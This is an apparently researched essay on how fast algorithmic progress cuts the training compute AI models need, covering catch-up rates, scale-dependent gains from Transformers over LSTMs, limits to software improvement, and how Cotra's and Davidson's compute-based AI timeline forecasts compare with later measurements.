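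A December 2025 analysis measured how fast the training compute needed for a given capability fell among models released between 2023 and 2025. It used Epoch AI's estimates of training compute and an index that averages ten benchmarks. At every fifth point on the index, it identified each model that reached that level with less compute than any earlier model, then fitted a line through these models. The median slope was a 16-fold reduction in compute a year. An average that gave more weight to levels with more data was 57-fold.

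The individual slopes ranged from 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year. The steepest was for the 45-point level, which xAI's Grok 3 was the first model on record to reach. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later, apparently with a tenth of the compute. Anthropic already had better methods than xAI, so the slope doesn't mean that methods improved tenfold in that week.

A critic objected that the result depended entirely on Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1 model, whose developers are widely thought to have made up for inefficient methods with enormous amounts of compute. If so, the analysis mostly measured how easy it is to improve on an inefficient model. The author repeated the calculation without those two models. The weighted average fell from 57-fold to 44-fold, and the median stayed at 16-fold. At three levels that neither model affected, the rates were between 16-fold and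 26-fold. The critic accepted that the objection was wrong as stated, though the drop in the average shows how much one or two models can affect it.

Other problems with the data remain:

- Developers have increasingly tuned their models to the kinds of benchmarks in the index, and some test questions have leaked into training text. Both make newer models look more capable than they are.
- Newer models reason for longer when they answer, and the analysis counts only training compute.
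- Picking the model with the lowest compute at each level also picks out errors. An early version of the analysis found a 200-fold annual reduction, largely because Epoch AI's database had the wrong compute for a couple of models.
- GPT-4 was the first model in the data to pass the 5-, 10-, 15- and 20-point levels. Weaker and cheaper models had probably passed some of these earlier, but they had no compute estimate or no score. The starting compute at those levels is therefore too high, and so are the slopes.

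Most of these errors push the estimate up. The author's overall estimate was a 20-fold reduction a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure lay between 2-fold and 200-fold. For the next year's reduction for one particular score, the author expected 20-fold and the critic about 13-fold, a small difference for this subject. Both thought threefold was too low for catch-up.

### First versions and rebuilt ones

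Individual cases show where these savings come from. In the table, a GPU-year is one graphics processor running for a year, and an H100 is a processor Nvidia introduced in 2022.

| Capability | Earlier cost | Later cost | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dota 2 at the level of OpenAI Five | 6.7e22 FLOP (2019) | 1.3e22 FLOP (2019) | 5-fold |
| Go at the level of ELF OpenGo | 74 GPU-years (2018) | 1.4 GPU-years (2019) | About 50-fold |
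| Text prediction at the level of the smallest GPT-2 | 45 minutes on eight H100s (2024) | 3 minutes on eight H100s (2025) | 15-fold |
| Benchmark scores of the largest GPT-2 | $43,000 (2019) | $73 (2026) | About 600-fold |

OpenAI Five is the Dota 2 system that beat the world champions in 2019. Its developers trained it for ten months while they kept changing the network and the game itself changed. They then trained a new version from scratch with the final design. It took two months and a fifth of the compute, and it won 98 percent of its games against the original. This saving required no new ideas, because part of the first run's compute had gone into finding the design that the second run started with.

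In Go, DeepMind's AlphaZero learned from games against itself on thousands of specialized chips in 2017. Facebook repeated the method with ELF OpenGo, which used about 2,000 graphics processors for two weeks. David Wu's program KataGo then surpassed ELF's final version after 19 days on fewer than 30 processors. Wu tested six of his improvements by removing them one at a time. Four would work in other games too, and together they made training about 3.6 times as fast. The other two, which use knowledge specific to Go, gave a further factor of about 2.6. The remaining part of the 50-fold saving presumably came from details such as the choice of network sizes and settings. (The comparison is with ELF because AlphaZero ran on different chips and DeepMind never released it.)

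The GPT-2 figures are from Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI. He estimates that OpenAI trained the largest GPT-2 for a week on 32 cloud computers at $8 an hour each. In January 2026 his own program matched GPT-2's benchmark scores in three hours on one machine with eight H100s. Some of the 600-fold saving comes from cheaper hardware. Running at full speed, the 2019 computers could have done about 8e21 FLOP in that week, and the 2026 machine could do about 9e19 in three hours. So the computation fell roughly 90-fold, and each FLOP became about six times cheaper.

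A 90-fold reduction over seven years averages 1.9-fold a year, the same rate as in Patel and Han's experiments. The agreement makes sense because both estimates compare small models pretrained with public methods.

The cost of training the smallest GPT-2 fell much faster. In 2024 the programmer Keller Jordan turned its training into a public race to reach a fixed error on a fixed collection of text. In under eight months, contestants cut the time from 45 minutes to 3, and the amount of text from 10 billion tokens to about 0.7 billion. They couldn't improve the data, so all the gain came from better training methods and better use of the hardware. But few people had previously tried hard to train such a small model quickly. Sudden attention to one target can produce years' worth of savings in months, so it would be a mistake to expect that rate to continue.

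The same reasoning applies to the newest models, with much less certainty. In the comments on backslashN's post, Nesov guesses that the methods Anthropic developed in 2026, after pretraining Claude Fable 5, increase effective compute about threefold. If Fable 5 took 3e26 FLOP, rebuilding it with those methods would take about 1e26 FLOP.

### Learning from a model that already exists

A rebuilt model may take less compute to train because its developer copied from an earlier model, usually through distillation. In distillation, a smaller "student" model trains on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". The student's training compute doesn't include the compute used to train the teacher.

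The catch-up analysis checked its 60-fold result against two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out in 2025, seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, and scored higher on most tests. It took about 7.8e23 FLOP to train, a tenth as much as the older model, which implies a 40-fold reduction per year. But Alibaba gave the newer model its reasoning skills largely by distillation from bigger Qwen3 models, the largest of which took about 4.8e24 FLOP by the 6ND rule. That teacher and the student together took 5.5e24 FLOP, compared with 7.8e24 for Qwen2.5-72B, so counting both reduces the saving from tenfold to 1.4-fold.

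The two models scored nearly the same before the reasoning stage, so more efficient pretraining accounted for a real part of the gain. The newer model also writes much longer answers, which made it more expensive to run on the benchmarks despite its size.

Help from an earlier model can be much less obvious. Karpathy's 2026 program was trained on FineWeb-Edu, a public collection of educational web pages. Meta's Llama 3 70B graded several hundred thousand pages for educational value, and a small program trained on those grades filtered the rest. Llama 3 70B took about 6e24 FLOP to train, some 70,000 times as much as the GPT-2 rebuild could have used. OpenAI had no comparable model in 2019 and filtered its web pages by how many votes they had received on Reddit.

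Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from their main estimate because they wanted to relate capability to the compute of the final training run. The exclusion can't be complete, since developers often don't disclose distillation. The catch-up analysis includes distilled models, on the grounds that existing models will normally help to train later ones. This is reasonable for predicting when a small company will be able to match today's best models, because the company won't have to train the teacher model itself.

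The developers of the first human-level AI will have no other human-level AI to copy. They can use weaker models to filter text, write exercises and check answers, but the frontier estimates already include the benefit of that help. The rate to apply to Cotra's figures or the Direct Approach is therefore the frontier rate, about sixfold and perhaps tenfold a year, rather than the 16- to 60-fold rate at which other developers catch up.

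## Whether efficiency gains apply at other scales, and where they could end

Dividing an old estimate by six for every year since it was made assumes that a better method saves the same fraction of compute in training runs of any size. Researchers measured these savings on runs of about 1e26 FLOP at most, and often on far smaller ones. The estimates that forecasters want to discount lie between about 1e29 and 1e38 FLOP. A method that halves the compute of a small run might cut the compute of a huge run a thousandfold, or not at all. The discount also can't grow forever, because some amount of computation must be too small to produce a human-level mind.

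### Improvements that don't multiply

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out where the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and Besiroglu estimated for 2012 to 2023 came from. They started with a small, 3.6-million-parameter Transformer, the type of network used in nearly all current language models. They replaced one modern component at a time with an older one and measured how much more compute the network then needed to reach the same error.

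Most of the changes saved little compute. A newer activation function, the formula that sets how strongly each artificial neuron responds, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.17. A better way of encoding the position of each word reduced it by a factor of 1.44. Moving a normalization step, which keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range, reduced it by a factor of 1.87. Replacing simple gradient descent with a newer algorithm for adjusting the parameters reduced it by a factor of 1.67, and different schedules for the size of the adjustments made less than 5 percent difference.

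The changes saved even less together than these figures suggest. When Gundlach and colleagues reverted four components at once, efficiency fell 1.33-fold, although the separate savings multiplied to 3.55-fold. They also compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM, the leading type of language network before 2017, which reads text in order and keeps a running summary. The separate savings multiplied to 21.7-fold, but the measured saving was 7.9-fold.

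They attribute this to researchers tuning the parts of a network to work together, so an old part does worse in a new network than it did in the networks it was designed for. They compare it to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. Multiplying the savings reported in separate papers therefore tends to give too large a total.

Gundlach and colleagues then added other studies' estimates of the gains from better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and mixture-of-experts networks, which use only some of their parameters for each token. This brought the total gain at this scale to about 76-fold, leaving a factor of 290 unexplained.

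### A saving that grows with compute

The missing factor led them to train both types of network at a range of sizes. To reach an error of 5.3 nats per token, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer. To reach 4.4 nats, which takes a larger run, it needed 29 times as much. They then fitted curves to the results. For the LSTM and for a Transformer with early components, these are

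$$L_{\text{LSTM}} = 1.9 + \frac{39.7}{C^{0.067}},\qquad L_{\text{Transformer}} = 1.9 + \frac{74.9}{C^{0.089}}$$

where C is training compute in FLOP. The Transformer's exponent is larger, so its error falls faster as compute grows. By these curves, an LSTM needs about 14 times as much compute to match a Transformer trained with 1e16 FLOP, 130 times as much at 1e19 and 1,300 times as much at 1e22. Each tenfold increase in compute roughly doubles the saving.

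A second saving also grows with scale. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on larger models, and the Chinchilla rule corrected that advice two years later. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the saving from this change using Hoffmann's formula, but didn't test it in an experiment. The calculated saving is 3.7-fold at 1.3e22 FLOP, the budget they take as typical of notable models in 2023.

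When extrapolated to that budget, the gains they counted multiply to 3,360-fold over LSTMs. The switch to Transformers that followed Kaplan's advice contributes 352-fold, the correction of that advice 3.7-fold, and all the other changes 2.6-fold. The first two account for 3.1 of the 3.5 orders of magnitude, or 88 percent on a logarithmic scale. If this is right, much of the progress that seemed to come from a steady stream of inventions came from two, which became more valuable as developers bought more compute. Epoch AI also thinks that a handful of such changes, along with better data, may explain much of the measured progress.

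Progress at a fixed budget would then have been much slower. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the total gain at 1e16 FLOP could be as little as 20-fold, less than the 32-fold Moore's law would deliver in ten years. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from Forethought, a research organization that studies the effects of advanced AI, draws on an earlier version of their results. Efficiency doubled about every 7 months as compute grew, but it would have doubled only about every 13 months with compute fixed at 1e18 FLOP.

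### The choice of reference method

When savings depend on scale, the measured rate of progress depends on which older method an analyst uses as the reference. Suppose a developer trains the same early-style Transformer with 1e20 FLOP one year, 1e21 the next and 1e22 the year after. According to the fitted curves, an LSTM would need 280, 600 and 1,300 times as much compute to match these models. An analyst who used the LSTM as the reference would conclude that methods are improving about 2.1-fold a year. An analyst who used the first year's Transformer would correctly find no improvement, because only the budget changed.

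Gundlach and colleagues give a similar example with mixture-of-experts Transformers trained on growing budgets. The efficiency of these models improves by 63 percent a year when measured against LSTMs, but does not improve when measured against ordinary Transformers, because they are always twice as efficient as ordinary Transformers.

Cotra's estimate and the Direct Approach both assume methods from after 2017, so the right baseline for each is a Transformer. Both estimates already include the gain of Transformers over LSTMs, so a forecaster who subtracted any part of that gain would count it twice.

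The gain from correcting Kaplan's advice also mostly can't be subtracted from the compute estimates, because they don't assume that advice. Gundlach and colleagues' formula implies that a developer who followed it with 1e31 FLOP would use about 35,000 times as much compute as necessary. That developer would train 1.5e17 parameters on only 1.1e13 tokens, whereas Cotra allowed about two samples for each parameter. The Direct Approach starts from Hoffmann's law, so it already includes the correction.

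The sixfold annual rate doesn't have the LSTM problem, because Ho and colleagues derived it from recent language models, nearly all of them Transformers. It could still be misleading, because their formula gives extra compute the same effect in every year. If newer methods get more out of extra compute than older ones did, the formula would wrongly apply that advantage at every scale.

### Extrapolating from 29 million parameters

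The largest Transformer that Gundlach and colleagues trained had 29 million parameters. At 40 tokens per parameter, training it took about 2e17 FLOP by the 6ND rule, so the 3,360-fold figure requires extrapolating about 65,000-fold in compute. Their curves fit the measurements closely, but a small inaccuracy in the slope grows over such a distance. When they changed the gap between the two exponents by 25 percent in either direction, while holding the error at 1e16 FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold.

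The LSTM may also have been at a disadvantage because developers spent years learning how to scale up Transformers, and hardly anyone did the same for LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better settings might narrow the gap. Researchers long believed, for example, that Transformers trained much worse with simple gradient descent, until a 2025 study found settings that removed most of the difference.

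Small experiments can't show that a compute saving is the same at every scale. Gundlach and colleagues treat the components added since 2017 as equally useful at every scale because the scaling exponents are so close, 0.093 with them and 0.089 without. But the two curves imply a saving of about 1.1-fold at 1e16 FLOP and 5-fold at 1e31. They also count mixture-of-experts networks as a constant twofold saving, while two studies cited by Forethought found savings that rise with compute, one 7-fold at 1e22 FLOP and the other 20-fold at 1e20.

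Some efficiency gains shrink with scale instead. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* found that filtering the training text helps when compute is limited, but that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all. Part of the 12-fold gain from better data that Patel and Han measured at 1e19 FLOP might therefore disappear at 1e30 FLOP. Reinforcement learning probably becomes more useful with scale, since a model has to succeed occasionally before there is anything to reward, but no experiment has cleanly measured this.

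To see how this could affect the large estimates, suppose a new method halves the compute needed in a run of 1e20 FLOP, and its advantage grows with scale as fast as the Transformer's did over the LSTM. In a run of 1e30 FLOP, it would cut the compute needed by a factor of about 3,800. A forecaster who applied only the measured factor of two would overestimate the requirement by a factor of 1,900. But a developer limited to 1e24 FLOP would get only a 40-fold reduction, because the rest of the saving appears only in larger runs. Forethought points out that a cap on the size of training runs would, for the same reason, slow progress more than earlier estimates implied.

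### What it takes to find a better method

Developers also need compute to discover these methods. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found that the final training runs for released models accounted for 9.6 percent of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024. The share was 12.3 percent at Z.ai and 22.6 percent at MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese companies. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models. These are shares of spending, and chips sit idle more often during experiments than during final runs, so the final runs' share of the FLOP is probably higher.

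Spending on compute has since grown. Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training and research compute in 2025, out of about $9.7 billion in total expenses, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, though the $50 billion, also Epoch AI's figure, covers all uses, including serving customers.

At OpenAI's 2024 ratio, research and final runs together cost about ten times as much as the final runs alone. If spending triples every year, all the previous years add up to half of the current one, so the whole search so far costs about 15 times as much as the current year's final runs. That is a little over one order of magnitude, whereas evolution's total computation exceeds that of a single human lifetime by 17 orders of magnitude. The comparison favors the engineers, because their search is unfinished and the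 remaining discoveries may be harder.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, model how progress in methods depends on experiments:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

A is the efficiency of the methods, and E is the compute spent on experiments. λ measures how much additional experiments help, and β measures how quickly new improvements become harder to find. If E keeps growing at a steady exponential rate, A's exponential growth rate eventually settles at λ/β times that of E. A cited estimate of this ratio for OpenAI is about 0.95.

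The model implies that progress would slow dramatically if experimental compute stopped growing. Suppose λ and β both equal 1, and experimental compute has been growing fourfold a year. Efficiency then also grows fourfold a year, or a millionfold in a decade. If experimental compute stays flat instead, efficiency improves by the same absolute amount every year and grows only 15-fold in a decade.

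Whitfill and colleagues apply this to METR's time horizons. They conclude that halving the growth rate of compute would halve the growth rate of the horizons, or reduce it by about 45 percent if the number of human researchers also matters. Recent data don't fit this very well. Until 2025, OpenAI's compute and its time horizons grew at nearly the same rate, but the best time horizons now grow about tenfold a year. Compute spending is growing only threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, and cheaper chips probably don't make up the difference. Something else must have contributed, perhaps the expansion of reinforcement learning or AI systems that do part of the research.

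The possibility that AI does the research matters a great deal here, but Whitfill and colleagues assume experimental compute is the bottleneck, so adding human or AI researchers makes no difference in their main model.

### How much room is left

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, assume instead that more thinking can partly substitute for more experiments. They model AI taking over all AI research while compute stays fixed. In their simulations, progress has about a 60 percent chance of speeding up at first, then slows as software approaches the limit of possible improvement, so the outcome depends on how far away that limit is.

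They estimate the distance in two stages. The first is the gap in learning efficiency between the AI that takes over the research and humans. They assume that training this AI takes 1e28 FLOP and that, once trained, it uses each FLOP as effectively as a human expert's brain does. A human lifetime takes about 1e24 FLOP, so people learn about four orders of magnitude more efficiently. They widen this estimate to a range of two to six orders of magnitude. The 1e28 figure may be too high, given how much Anthropic has achieved with less than 1e26 FLOP. If the first AI able to automate the research took 1e27 FLOP to train, the gap would be three orders of magnitude.

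The second stage runs from human learning to the limit. The table shows the factors that Davidson and Houlden multiply together.

| Improvement on human learning | Estimated factor |
|---|---|
| Far more training data for the size of the brain | 10 to 100,000 |
| More time spent on relevant material | 3 to 10 |
| Better material | 3 to 300 |
| No biological constraints on the learning algorithm | 3 to 100 |
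| Combining and extending what makes some people more able | 3 to 10 |
| A fundamentally better learning algorithm | 3 to 30 |
| Better coordination between copies | 3 to 10 |

The lower ends of the ranges multiply to about 4 orders of magnitude and the upper ends to 14. Davidson and Houlden reduced the upper figure to 10 because 14 seemed extremely high and some of the factors may overlap. The two stages together give 6 to 16 orders of magnitude. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) estimates about 12, but it takes the second stage from Davidson and Houlden, so the two estimates aren't independent.

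The largest factor rests on Shulman's idea that people die long before they have learned as much as their brains could. At one data point per second, a brain takes in only about 1e9 in 30 years, and by the Chinchilla formula a smaller network with more data could do equally well with 4 to 5 orders of magnitude less compute. But the same formula predicts that a brain-sized network, with 1e14 parameters and 1e9 tokens, would have the same error as a well-balanced one trained with about 1.3e19 FLOP, less than a twenty-thousandth of what GPT-3 took. People learn far more from their experience than such a network would, so the formula doesn't describe learning in brains, and the size of the saving is unknown.

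Researchers have at least measured some of the gains from better material. Patel and Han's 12-fold gain came from six years of work on data. Gundlach and colleagues report that most older web collections are within a factor of three of one another in efficiency. A 3-fold gain is therefore easy to believe, but a 300-fold gain is well beyond anything researchers have measured. A superb teacher might help a person much more than better filtering helps a language model, but nobody has expressed that advantage in FLOP.

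Biology constrains the brain. Signals travel through it slowly, each synapse adjusts itself using only nearby information, and the brain can't use one set of connection strengths in many places at once, as Transformers do. But computers have constraints too, such as the time it takes to fetch data from memory, and evolution shaped the brain's hardware and learning algorithm to fit each other.

The factor for human ability comes from a rough calculation in which each doubling of lifetime computation adds about 30 IQ points, so a gain of 100 points would take ten times as much. The upper part of this estimate can't be checked against data, because it covers scores beyond those of the ablest people.

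Readers raised similar doubts when the paper came out. One asked why a better learning algorithm should improve efficiency at most 30-fold rather than 300-fold or 3-million-fold, and found no argument in the paper that ruled out the larger numbers. Davidson agreed that this was the least grounded part of the estimate. He had asked various people how large the gains might be, and still considered the exercise informative because it could have turned up no large improvements. Another reader saw no strong reason to reduce 14 orders of magnitude to 10, because people have little experience with the limits of technology.

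Another objection was that language models owed much of their progress to the internet's huge existing stock of text, and that no number of AI researchers could find another. Davidson called the treatment of data one of the model's biggest weaknesses. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) later examined several versions of the problem and concluded that a shortage of data would slow such an acceleration but probably not stop it.

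### More ability or less compute

Davidson and Houlden's range of 6 to 16 orders of magnitude is an estimate of how much more capable AI could become with a fixed amount of training compute. The minimum compute for human-level AI depends on how far compute could fall while capability stays the same, and they say in a footnote that this second limit could be much closer. Even if the range is right, a forecaster can't simply subtract it from an estimate of required compute.

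An efficiency gain of sixteen orders of magnitude would reduce 1e28 FLOP to 1e12 FLOP, which a brain running at 1e15 FLOP/s performs in a thousandth of a second. A gain of eleven orders, the middle of the estimated range, would leave 100 seconds of brain activity. Even a gain of six orders would leave less than four months, and most infants that age can't sit up.

The fitted curves for LSTMs and Transformers show the same difference on a smaller scale. A Transformer trained with 1e22 FLOP does as well as an LSTM trained with 1,300 times as much. But to match an LSTM trained with 1e22 FLOP, a Transformer needs 1/220 as much compute. Any saving that grows with scale looks larger when developers use it to gain ability than when they use it to reduce compute.

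Some of the factors in the table barely reduce the compute requirement. For example, better communication between copies of an AI makes them a stronger team, but it doesn't reduce the FLOP needed to train that AI.

Davidson and Houlden cite an Epoch AI study in which the compute needed to match GPT-2 fell by two orders of magnitude in three years, and they know of no example of a much larger gain. A reader objected that this is weak evidence about how far ability could rise on a fixed compute budget, and Davidson agreed. The study is more relevant to how far the compute requirement could fall, but the drop it found is only a small part of the reduction that the higher estimates would need.

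Physics doesn't provide a useful minimum for the number of operations a learner needs. Forethought uses Landauer's principle to estimate that chips could eventually perform about three million times as many FLOP per joule as they do now, but that would only reduce the energy per operation. Davidson and Houlden's only example of something clearly impossible is training a human-level AI with the compute that GPT-4 uses for a single pass through its network. That is surely impossible, but it sets an extremely low minimum.

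The human lifetime's 1e24 FLOP is the lowest compute requirement with a working example behind it, though nobody has yet reproduced the learning algorithm involved. If efficiency gains cut requirements sixfold a year, the corrected Direct Approach figure of 1.7e29 FLOP would fall to that level in just under seven years, and Cotra's medium-horizon median of 3e34 FLOP would do so in about thirteen and a half. A forecaster who projects further reductions below 1e24 FLOP is assuming a way of learning more efficient than any human brain's.

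## What became of forecasts built on these estimates

The best-known forecasts that started from a compute requirement put transformative AI between 2040 and the early 2050s. By 2026, most people who work on such forecasts thought those dates were too late. If they were right, either the estimated requirements were too high or the forecasters underestimated how fast the means of meeting them would grow.

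### From FLOP to a year

Cotra's calculation finds the first year in which a developer could afford the training run:

$$S(t)\times H(t)\times A(t)\ \ge\ R_{2020}$$

S is what a developer will spend on the largest run, H is the number of FLOP a dollar buys, and A is the gain in training efficiency since 2020. Their product is effective compute. R is the compute required with 2020 methods.

In 2020 Cotra assumed that a dollar bought 1e17 FLOP and that this would double every two and a half years. She expected a billion-dollar run in 2025, with spending then doubling every two years until it reached 1 percent of the GDP of the largest economy, according to Hadshar, in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*. For the medium-horizon median of 3e34 FLOP, the calculation goes roughly as follows:

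- In 2025 a dollar buys 4e17 FLOP, so a billion dollars buys 4e26.
- If better methods halve the requirement every two years, they add a factor of 5.7 by then. That makes 2.3e27 effective FLOP, about 13 million times too little.
- The three trends together multiply effective compute by 2.6 a year, which closes the gap in 17 years, around 2042.

Cotra did this for her whole probability distribution instead of one value, and got a 10 percent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and almost 80 percent by 2100, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*. These are dates by which somebody could pay for the training run. Building and training the model would take longer.

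### A rate chosen on thin evidence

When Cotra announced her report, in *Draft report on AI timelines*, she warned that many of the inputs weren't well established. She also said that, of the four main components of her model, she had spent the least time on algorithmic progress.

Cotra's main source was Hernandez and Brown's finding that the compute needed to match AlexNet halved every 16 months. Hernandez and Brown also cited commercial software for a type of optimization problem, whose running time on fixed hardware had halved every 13 months for 21 years. A 2013 review of six other fields suggested halving times of 13 to 36 months, according to Paul Christiano, who knew the results. Cotra didn't examine that review in detail herself.

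She then chose slower rates than Hernandez and Brown had measured, with halving times of 2 to 3.5 years depending on the anchor. Image recognition had a clear benchmark that many researchers were trying to beat, whereas nobody could directly optimize the training of a transformative model that didn't exist yet. Such a model might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement. She wrote that there was "massive room for judgment" and that some readers would prefer to adjust the other way.

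Cotra's shading was reasonable given what she knew, and it accounts for little of the error. With the unshaded 16 months, the date in the example above moves only from 2042 to about 2039. Scott Alexander made the same point in a comment on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, writing that even if Cotra had rounded the AlexNet rate up, her forecast would still have been far too late.

She also capped the total efficiency gain for the rest of the century at 100-fold for the lifetime and short-horizon anchors and 1,000-fold for the medium-horizon anchor. Threefold growth each year would reach the 100-fold cap in just over four years.

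### Revisions and rival inputs

Cotra moved her median from 2050 to 2040 in August 2022 and raised her probability for 2036 from 15 to 35 percent. She explains why in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022). Three of her reasons bear directly on the calculation:

- **A lower target.** In 2020 she had pictured a model that could do nearly everything a remote worker does. Now she thought it would be enough to automate most of machine learning research, because AI that sped up AI research would soon produce AI that could do the rest.
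- **Shorter horizons.** A model that only has to speed up AI research may not need to learn unfamiliar skills as efficiently as a person. Developers could then skip the long meta-learning runs that had pushed her estimate up.
- **Cheaper computation.** Her figure for FLOP per dollar in 2020 had been nearly ten times too low. Nvidia's newest chip was about 2.5 times as powerful as the one she had used, large companies paid about 2.5 times less than the rental price, and developers kept their chips about 1.5 times as busy as she had assumed.

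The lower target and the shorter horizons reduce the compute requirement. The price correction does not change the requirement, but it brings the 2042 date forward by a little over two years. One reader asked whether she still assumed that efficiency doubled only every two and a half years, since newer data suggested that it doubled every year.

In the same year, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which superforecasters, people with excellent records in such contests, answered questions close to Cotra's inputs. When Hadshar put their median answers into Cotra's model and kept her compute requirements, the median date moved to about 2090. The superforecasters expected the largest training run of 2024 to cost $35 million, which an actual run had already exceeded by 2023, and spending to double only every 8.4 years. But they expected faster algorithmic progress than Cotra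 did, with a halving time of 1.6 years for image recognition.

The same distribution of compute requirements could give a date for human-level AI of 2050 or 2090, depending on what a forecaster believed about budgets and chip prices.

### Davidson's model and Crox's two corrections

Davidson's 2023 report, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, kept Cotra's framework and added a feedback loop. AI that can do part of the work of designing chips and training methods speeds up both, so effective compute grows faster as artificial general intelligence (AGI) gets closer. Davidson defines AGI as AI that can readily do all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, he expected it to take about three years to get from AI that could do 20 percent of jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI that could do all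 of them. With the model's default settings, full automation required 1e36 effective FLOP, measured against 2022 methods, and arrived around 2040.

In 2025 John Crox compared the model's assumptions with Epoch AI's measurements. Alexander reports in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* that, by this comparison, effective compute had grown 10.7-fold a year, while Cotra and Davidson had expected 3.6-fold. Both had been close on spending and on the price of computation. Their main error was on algorithmic progress, which improved efficiency threefold a year instead of the 1.3-fold they had expected. Alexander's explanation is that AlexNet's accuracy was easy to reach by 2019 and most of the possible savings had already been made, whereas the most advanced models of any year leave far more room for improvement.

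Crox's own figures, in *Takeoff speeds update* (2025), are further apart, at about 12-fold growth a year against an assumed 2.5-fold. Alexander also gives 3.6 as the growth of physical compute alone, so he may have used that number by mistake in one of the two places. Cotra's inputs for the years after 2025 imply 2.3- to 2.6-fold growth, which fits Crox's 2.5. If 2.5 is right, algorithmic progress explains only about half of the shortfall, because physical compute was also growing more than twice as fast as Davidson had assumed.

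Alexander writes that the model gives about 2030 once Crox puts in the measured growth. But Crox made two changes and reports the effect of each separately.

| Change to Davidson's model | Date of full automation |
|---|---|
| None | 2040 |
| Measured growth in effective compute | Late 2034 |
| Requirement cut from 1e36 to 2e32 effective FLOP | 2032 |
| Both | Late 2028 |

(The 2030 in his summary is a mean over several scenarios, some of which assume that growth slows.)

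Crox based the lower requirement on what AI could already do. He estimated that the best systems of 2024 were trained with about 1e27 effective FLOP and could automate 2.5 percent of AI research tasks. Davidson had assumed that going from 1 percent to 100 percent takes six orders of magnitude more compute, which implies that full automation requires 2e32 effective FLOP. Crox admits that the 2.5 percent figure is hard to support with data. His conservative scenario assumes that the 2024 systems could automate only 1 percent of tasks and that full automation takes eight orders of magnitude more compute, which raises the requirement to 1e35.

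### What a date of 2030 would show

Correcting the growth rate therefore doesn't show that Davidson's requirement was right, since a forecast of 2030 also depended on cutting that requirement 5,000-fold. Cotra's requirement is better supported. If methods become three times as efficient each year, Crox's 2e32 FLOP with 2022 methods is equivalent to about 2e33 with 2020 methods, which is close to the median of her genome anchor and well inside her range.

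But the date is a poor test of either. The table shows when a developer could afford the compute for each of three of Cotra's medians at different rates of algorithmic progress. It uses her 2020 assumptions about spending and prices but leaves out her caps.

| Median with 2020 methods | 1.4-fold a year | 3-fold a year | 6-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon, 1e31 FLOP | 2034 | 2028 | 2025 |
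| Medium horizon, 3e34 FLOP | 2042 | 2032 | 2029 |
| Long horizon, 1e38 FLOP | 2050 | 2037 | 2032 |

Changing the compute requirement by seven orders of magnitude shifts the forecast date by about 17 years if compute grows 1.4-fold a year, and by less than seven years if it grows sixfold. If transformative AI arrived in 2030, a forecaster could fit that date to a requirement of either 3e34 or 1e36 FLOP by slightly changing the assumed growth rates.

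Alexander notes that removing every anchor except the medium-horizon one would barely change Cotra's forecast, because the high and low anchors cancel out. This is true of her median but not of the spread, since her probability of an early date came mostly from the low anchors.

And nobody has yet observed an arrival in 2030. The corrected model agrees with other forecasts, several of which rest on the same trends.

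Older predictions show that a wrong method can produce a plausible date. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) reports that around 2000, Kurzweil and the DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg both predicted AGI in the late 2020s by estimating when computers would match the brain's speed. Their date now looks better than Cotra's 2050, though their method leaves out the compute needed for training. Moravec used the same method and predicted first 2010, then 2040.

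### A 2026 training run in 2020 compute

A more direct comparison uses existing models. Many of the leading models of 2026 took at most about 1e26 FLOP to train. To compare that figure with Cotra's medians, a forecaster has to multiply it by six years of efficiency gains to estimate how much compute the same result would have needed in 2020.

| Annual gain | Gain over six years | Equivalent in 2020 | Position among Cotra's medians |
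|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold | 4.8-fold | 4.8e26 FLOP | One-twentieth of the lifetime median (1e28) |
| 3-fold | 730-fold | 7.3e28 FLOP | 7 times the lifetime median, 1/140 of the short-horizon median |
| 6-fold | 47,000-fold | 4.7e30 FLOP | Half the short-horizon median, 1/6,400 of the medium-horizon median |

The leading models of 2026 wouldn't have reached even Cotra's lowest median if algorithms had improved at roughly the rate she assumed. At the rate of algorithmic progress that Ho and colleagues measured for recent frontier models, they are within a factor of about two of her short-horizon median, and a run of 3e26 FLOP, the size Nesov considers possible for Claude Fable 5, would exceed it.

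The sixfold row probably overstates the total, because Ho and colleagues estimated that rate from fairly recent models. The 2024 study of language models from 2012 to 2023 found a rate closer to threefold. Three years at each rate would give a gain of about 5,800-fold and a 2020 equivalent of 5.8e29 FLOP, a seventeenth of the short-horizon median. These calculations also assume that a single multiplier works at every scale, and the comparison of Transformers with LSTMs gives good reason to doubt that.

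### Whether the target has been reached

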